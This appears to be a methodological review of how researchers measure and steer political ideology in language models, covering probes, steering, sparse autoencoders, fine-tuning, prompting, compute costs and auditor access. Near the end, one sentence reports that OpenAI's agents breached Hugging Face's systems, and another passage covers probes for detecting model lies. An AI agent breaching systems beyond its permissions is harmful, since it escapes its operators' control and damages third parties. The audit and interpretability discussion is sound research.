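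Two directions at right angles can still give matching scores. If the economic direction is (1, 0) and the social direction is (0, 1), then texts with activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1) each get the same score on both. Whether the two scores are independent therefore depends on the texts as well as the angle between the directions.

### The test on new statements

The second result comes from an out-of-distribution test, in which Hu and colleagues ran the probes on statements of a different kind from the training data, based on the 8values questionnaire and AllSides' "Rate Your Bias" quiz. The probe trained on a single left-right axis became less accurate on these statements, while the four separate probes stayed accurate. This finding is more useful than the similarity scores because it suggests that dividing the training data by dimension has a practical benefit.

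The new statements aren't entirely new, however, because the keywords also came from 8values and the headlines from AllSides. One of the published test examples recommends "progressive wealth taxes" and "redistribution", which closely match two of the keywords GPT-4o used for the economic left. A probe that had mostly learned to recognise those phrases would do well on both sets.

The comparison also has two versions. In the first, each probe classifies only statements from its own dimension, so the dimension of each statement must be known in advance. In the second, every probe classifies the whole test set, including statements about subjects absent from its training data. If the economic probe does well in the second version, it can distinguish left from right on abortion and immigration. This strong generalisation is evidence that the probe has found a general left-right direction rather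 than a purely economic one.

### Steering along one dimension

The team also used the vectors to change what the models write. They added a left-leaning economic vector to single layers of Llama3-8B and measured how the later activations moved. Intermediate layers worked best, while changing a very early or very late layer either pushed the activations far from their normal range or hardly moved them. When the team changed layer 15, the activations for both left-wing and right-wing statements had moved by layer 30 towards the region where left-wing statements normally lie.

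Mistral-7B was asked whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, with and without steering applied to layers 15 to 25. The model gave both sides without steering and challenged the idea when steered left. When steered right at a strength of 2, it began "That's absolutely right!", and at 2.5 it produced a string of words such as "support fully support agree agree".

These examples show that an economic vector can change an economic answer. Hu and colleagues don't report what the same vector does to answers about abortion or immigration, so the experiment doesn't show whether the dimensions can be separated. Steering with each of the four vectors in turn and measuring the change on all four dimensions would test this.

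The models sometimes resisted steering on healthcare, which the team attributes to the mostly American headlines. Another possible reason is that healthcare isn't one of the three economic topics. It is one of the largest economic disputes between left and right, so if the economic direction doesn't carry over to it, that direction may be partly specific to taxes, jobs and banks.

### Dimensions or subject matter?

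That problem affects the whole dataset. Every economic statement is about economic news and every civil statement is about civil rights, guns or a similar topic, so dimension and subject matter always change together. We would expect separate vectors whether the model represented economic and civil ideology separately or had one general political direction plus the vocabulary of each subject. Hu and colleagues assume that activations from different dimensions don't overlap, because their definitions of the dimensions don't.

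The prompt given to GPT-4o blurs the dimensions further, because it told the model to pretend to be a left-leaning or right-leaning assistant and then to support a specific concept in one dimension. The general label may have brought left-wing or right-wing phrasing from other dimensions into the statements.

A crossed design would settle the matter. Researchers would write about the same topic from every combination of positions, as in this invented example about cannabis:

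| | Economic left | Economic right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil liberty | Adults should be free to use it, and a public company should sell it. | Adults should be free to use it, and private shops should compete to sell it. |
| Civil authority | The police should enforce a ban, and taxes should pay for treatment. | The police should enforce a ban, and users should pay for their own treatment. |

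The economic probe would be trained on some topics and tested on others. If it measured only economics, it would score close to 100% on the economic positions and 50% on the civil ones. A probe that measured left against right in general would classify the top-left and bottom-right statements correctly and perform at chance on the other two, so it would score about 75% on both dimensions.

This design suits only some topics, so the researchers would first have to find out which dimensions each topic involves. They could use the procedure from *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o independently placed both sides of 28 debates on an economic and a social dimension, and could mark either dimension as "not engaged". Topics that involve both dimensions would be the most useful.

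The researchers should also keep all statements about one headline together, in either the training data or the test data. Hu and colleagues describe the split but don't mention doing this. With about ten statements per headline, even a random split into equal halves would leave 99.8% of the test statements with at least one statement about the same headline in the training data. GPT-4o may reuse phrases when it argues the same side of the same story several times, and a probe can learn those phrases. Recognising the headline alone wouldn't give away the answer, because each headline has statements from both sides. The reported accuracies are therefore probably somewhat higher than the probes would achieve on new headlines.

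### What sparse autoencoders add

All the probes so far start from labels that a researcher chose. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. One reason to use it is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains. The autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from z. Training minimises

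‖x − decoder(z)‖² + λ Σ|z|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them.

Suppose there are three possible features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). To rebuild the activation (3, 3), the autoencoder could use the first two at strength 3 each, for a total of 6. It could also use only the third at a strength of about 4.2, which incurs a smaller penalty.

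Because of this preference, a sparse autoencoder can merge political dimensions that usually occur together. If the first number stands for free markets and the second for tradition, and most texts that support one also support the other, the autoencoder may learn a single "conservative" feature, even if the model represents the two separately.

Tam trained autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for tweets by members of Congress, expanding 4,096 numbers to 32,768 features. The penalty described above left more than 27,000 features active for the average tweet, so Tam switched to a version that allows only the 64 strongest features to be active. At layer 18, a probe that used these features to predict a tweet's party had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the original activations, so the features preserve most of the partisan information.

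Tam then examined the ten features with the most weight in that probe. The 30 tweets that most strongly activated one of them were all Republican and attacked the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Another feature responded to voting rights and threats to democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. A third responded to heated language from both parties, and its top 30 tweets were split 16 to 14 between them.

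These features are easier to interpret than a single partisan direction, but they don't correspond to political dimensions. The Republican feature combines taxes, borders and free speech, which belong to three different dimensions in Hu's scheme. They are linked because one party complained about all three at the same time. Tam also picked the features for their ability to predict party, which favours combinations of issues associated with a party over economic or social ideology.

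Still, researchers could use the method to estimate how much of a partisan direction is economic and how much is social. In the follow-up study, Tam measured how closely each feature aligns with the partisan direction. Researchers could label each feature as economic, social or neither, then use these measurements to make the estimate. Features like the Republican one would be hard to label, which would itself show that the dimensions are entangled.

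### Is Europe's left-right axis the same one?

Separability also matters between countries, because "left" may mean different things in Washington and Strasbourg. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a Brown University thesis, repeated Kim's test on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The target was a left-right score from their voting records, calculated in much the same way as DW-NOMINATE. The table gives the correlation for the best attention head in each model:

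| Model | US Congress, 2019 to 2021 | European Parliament | US names, non-political task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.415 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.458 | 0.692 |

The European results are much weaker. The politicians' earlier period doesn't explain this, because the correlations for members of Congress who served between 1999 and 2005 were still 0.798 to 0.874. The models may encode less information about European politicians, or the European left-right axis may not match an American one well. Nourji's data can't distinguish these explanations.

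For the last column, Nourji gave the models the names of US politicians and asked them only to spell each name backwards. The probes still predicted ideology well, which means much of the signal comes from the name alone and may reflect little more than the politician's party.

Nourji also ranked the attention heads in each model by how well they predicted the scores. The rankings for Congress and the European Parliament correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.92, and with the ranking for the spelling task at 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji concludes that the two political systems partly share a structure inside the models.

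The rankings show which heads carry information about ideology, but not whether those heads represent American and European ideology in the same way. A head's output is a vector of many numbers, so American ideology could lie along one direction and European ideology along a perpendicular one, and the head would rank highly for both. The same heads might also be good at predicting any fact about a politician, such as age or home region. Testing such facts would be a better control than the spelling task, because the political prompt could stay the same.

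Researchers could check for a shared direction by applying the probes fitted on Congress to the European politicians without refitting them. In Kim's similar test with parties around the world, the Llama 2 probes did moderately well overall but failed in some countries, which suggests that part of the direction is shared.

The European voting data also contain a second dimension, support for European integration, which Nourji left out. It would be a good test of whether political dimensions can be told apart, because politicians who oppose integration can be on the left or the right. A probe for integration that worked equally well on left-wing and right-wing politicians would detect something that a single left-right axis can't represent.

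## What data, access and computing does each method need?

Researchers often choose a method according to what they can get: labelled examples, a model's weights, or time on a GPU, the kind of processor that trains and runs these models. Hu and colleagues offer a starting point in a table that compares their own study with three earlier ones. Röttger's critique of the Political Compass Test (PCT) stands for prompting, *PoliTune* for fine-tuning and Kim's study of lawmakers for probing:

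| Study | Method | Interpretable | Separates dimensions | Dimensions | Topics | Data collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Röttger | Prompting | No | No | 2 | 6 | None |
| *PoliTune* | DPO | No | No | 2 | Not applicable | About 5,000 |
| Kim | Linear probes | Yes | No | 1 | 9 | About 500 |
| Hu | Linear probes and two other kinds of concept vector | Yes | Yes | 4 | 17 | About 10,000 |

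Hu's team marks only its own study "yes" for separating dimensions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The topics column also counts different things for the two studies. Kim's nine topics are the subjects of the steered essays and were not used to fit the probes, while Hu's 17 are the subjects of the training data.

The last column is the easiest to misread because each row counts something different. For *PoliTune*, the 5,000 items are preference pairs, 2,356 left-leaning and 2,825 right-leaning, and each fine-tuned model was trained on only one of the two sets. The count excludes the 20,000 social media posts that Agiza and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. For Kim, the 500 refers to 552 prompts that differ only in a politician's name. A script could generate these prompts in seconds, and the valuable part of the data is the DW-NOMINATE scores, which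 already existed.

GPT-4o wrote Hu's 10,000 statements, roughly ten for each of 970 headlines. Statements about the same headline have a lot in common, so they give less information than as many unrelated ones would. If we count Hu's headlines and Kim's politicians instead, Hu's dataset is less than twice as large as Kim's, not 20 times.

### What each method costs to run

This table adds the requirements that Hu's leaves out, with steering as a separate method:

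| Method | Labelled data | Model calls | Access | Hardware | What it explains | Main source of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | None for training | 62 for one PCT run, 18,600 for 300 versions of the prompt | Text only | Any computer, if a company hosts the model | Which stances a model expresses, and when | Wording, format and the apparent asker |
| Fine-tuning | From 100 to over 30,000 examples | The training itself, plus full tests before and after | Tuning interface or open weights | One GPU for 8 billion parameters | How easily stances change | Side effects of training |
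| Probing | From 552 names to 190,491 tweets | One pass per example | Open weights | One GPU for 8 billion parameters | What information the activations contain | Names, topics or style that go with party |
| Steering | The same as for the probe | 378 essays per model in Kim's study | Open weights | One GPU for 8 billion parameters | Whether a direction can change the output | Unnaturally strong changes |

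Most of the computing for prompting goes to repeating the questions. Debevc and colleagues say their most fundamental finding is that a single pass through the Political Compass Test (PCT) is unreliable. They used 300 prompt versions with one call for each of the test's 62 statements, which makes 18,600 calls for each model at each level of numerical precision.

Fine-tuning a small model takes little computing power. Agiza and colleagues trained on a single Nvidia A40 GPU, which has 48 gigabytes (GB) of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. They used 64 examples per update, so one pass through the 2,800 right-leaning pairs took 44 updates. Preparing the data probably required more memory, because Llama 3 70B, which filtered the posts and wrote the answers, takes up 140 GB unless it is compressed. Good controls also add computing time, since training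 one model on left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and non-political data with three random seeds each takes 12 runs.

The cost of probing depends heavily on what the researcher saves. Tam stored 6.6 terabytes of activations for the tweets by members of Congress, but the vectors for the last token of each tweet took up only about 50 GB. That figure is easy to check:

190,491 tweets × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 50 GB

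The full set is about 130 times as large, presumably because it includes a vector for every token. By the same calculation, the activations for Kim's 552 prompts take up 145 megabytes, which any laptop can hold.

Tam's final analysis took more than 50 hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU. This included training 70 sparse autoencoders, so the probes alone would have needed less time. Settling on that analysis took more than 1,000 GPU hours, so an estimate based only on the published run could be 20 times too low.

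### Why can 552 examples be enough?

Each of Kim's probes had 128 weights, one for each number in an attention head's activation. Two-fold cross-validation left 276 politicians to fit them on. Even if the labels were random, an unpenalised probe of this size would account for about 128/276, or 46%, of their variation in the training half, but it would predict the labels in the other half no better than chance.

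A probe on a whole layer would have 4,096 weights. With only 276 examples, it could fit almost any set of labels perfectly, so we could learn nothing from how well it fits the training data.

The penalty in ridge regression reduces this problem. Along each independent direction in which the activations vary, it multiplies the unpenalised weight by

d² / (d² + λ)

where d² is the sum of the squared activations along that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the weight would hardly change if d² were 200, and it would almost vanish if d² were 0.02. The penalty therefore makes the probe rely on the directions in which the prompts differ most. It made little difference for Kim and colleagues, whose probes each read a single head, but a whole-layer probe would depend on it much more.

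A few hundred examples can thus be enough if the label matches one of the largest differences between the prompts. Kim's prompts were identical except for the name, and party is one of the best-known facts about a member of Congress. But a probe fitted only on prompts like these hasn't been trained to ignore differences in topic or style, so it may fail on speeches or tweets even if its score on new names is excellent.

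In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) also found that probes for detecting lies can work well with little data but are much less accurate on types of lie they weren't trained on. They tested four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes with access to one hidden layer reached an AUC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. With 3,000 transcripts and every layer they tested, the AUC averaged 0.99 on the type of lie used in training, but only 0.67 on other types.

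Extra transcripts of the original type usually made the probes slightly worse on the other types. This finding is about lying, but it probably applies to political stance too. If a political probe fails on new material, the researcher needs more varied texts, and adding more of the same type could make the probe worse.

### Picking the best of 1,024 heads

Kim's main results come from the best-scoring attention head in each model, and the highest of 1,024 scores is always partly luck. Luck has a larger effect when there are fewer examples. With Kim's 552 politicians, chance alone would give the best head a correlation of only about 0.14, but with 50 politicians it would give about 0.45, which could easily be mistaken for a real finding.

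Luck in selecting the best heads explains very little of Kim's result. The ten best heads in Llama 2 all scored between 0.837 and 0.854, so choosing a different one of them would barely change the score. The team also chose its heads using data on lawmakers and then tested them on news outlets, so the selection couldn't have inflated the score on the outlets. A smaller study should likewise choose the head on one set of politicians and report its score on another.

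### What do closed weights rule out?

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as some activations or token probabilities, and white-box access gives a full view. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access.

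This rules out fitting a probe, steering the model and comparing the assistant with its base version. Fine-tuning has been a partial exception. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a service that trains the company's models on a customer's pairs of responses without releasing the weights. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the platform lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

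Companies also retire closed models. OpenAI scheduled the last listed versions of GPT-3.5, the source of much of the early evidence, to shut down in October 2026 and the original GPT-5 to shut down on 11 December. Most outsiders will then be unable to repeat the published tests of these models, but anyone who keeps a copy of Llama 2 can rerun Kim's experiments indefinitely.

For some questions, outsiders lose little by not seeing a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues also estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. The slant of a model's answers is also a property of its outputs, so an outsider who can run many prompts should be able to measure it well.

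Access to hidden layers mattered more for detecting lies. Without it, 3,000 transcripts gave an AUC of 0.90, slightly lower than the AUC from 100 transcripts with access to one layer. Studying what a model represents but doesn't express is closer to lie detection.

Researchers without access to a model's internals can still test a few predictions about them using only its text output. Bućan and colleagues reason that if ideology lies along a direction with a limited range, increasingly extreme personas should eventually have less effect, or even a reversed one. Their models did give less extreme answers under the most extreme libertarian persona than under a milder one. This fits the prediction, but the persona's wording could also have caused it, so the result is weak evidence about activations.

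### From 8 billion parameters to the strongest models

Most of the political results from probing and steering come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, even though the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of overall capability. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

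The best open models are much larger than the ones researchers usually probe. Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, takes up about 470 GB at two bytes per weight, more than three times the memory of Tam's GPU. Political scientists can download it but may not have the hardware to run it.

The strongest models probably also represent the difference between left and right. In Hu's tests, the average accuracy of the logistic probe rose from 92.8% in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 94.5% with 3 billion and 96.5% with 8 billion. The simpler difference of means improved from about 75% in the two smaller models to 92% in the largest. Kozlowski's experiments with political roles gave similar results in models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

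The best layers, heads and steering strengths are much less likely to carry over, so researchers would have to find them again for each model. In Goyal's study, nearly all the benefit of access to the internals of Llama and Qwen came from the hidden layer closest to the output, while probes on Mistral kept improving with deeper layers. The strongest current models also often write long reasoning before they answer. Activations at the end of the prompt come before that reasoning, so they may predict the final answer less well than they do in the small models.

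### One question, three researchers

Suppose that an auditor, a developer and a political scientist all want to know whether an assistant slants its summaries of tax bills.

The auditor works outside the company and has only black-box access, so prompting is the obvious choice. A reasonable design would use 100 bills, half from each party, with ten wordings of the request and three kinds of user: one who reveals nothing, one liberal and one conservative. This would produce 3,000 summaries, and people from both parties could grade a sample of them.

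The auditor could also ask the company for activations from one layer, but the study shouldn't depend on getting them. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

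The developer can use every method, but should start with the auditor's test, because a probe can't show whether users receive slanted summaries. If the test finds a slant, the developer can compare the model before and after each stage of training, retrain copies on different data, and check whether removing a political direction reduces the slant more than removing random ones. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss, so the developer should include real users' requests in the test.

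The political scientist wants to use the summaries in research and is free to choose the model. An open model with 8 billion parameters runs on one GPU, and other researchers can repeat the work if they use the same weights. The first step, which again needs only prompting, is to compare the model's summaries with human ones, separately for each party's bills.

Probing becomes attractive if the political scientist also wants to place the bills' sponsors on a left-right scale. Asking a model to compare every pair of 552 politicians would take 152,076 calls, while a probe needs one pass for each politician. However, the probe needs known scores for some of the politicians, so it can't replace the comparisons in a parliament that no one has scored yet.
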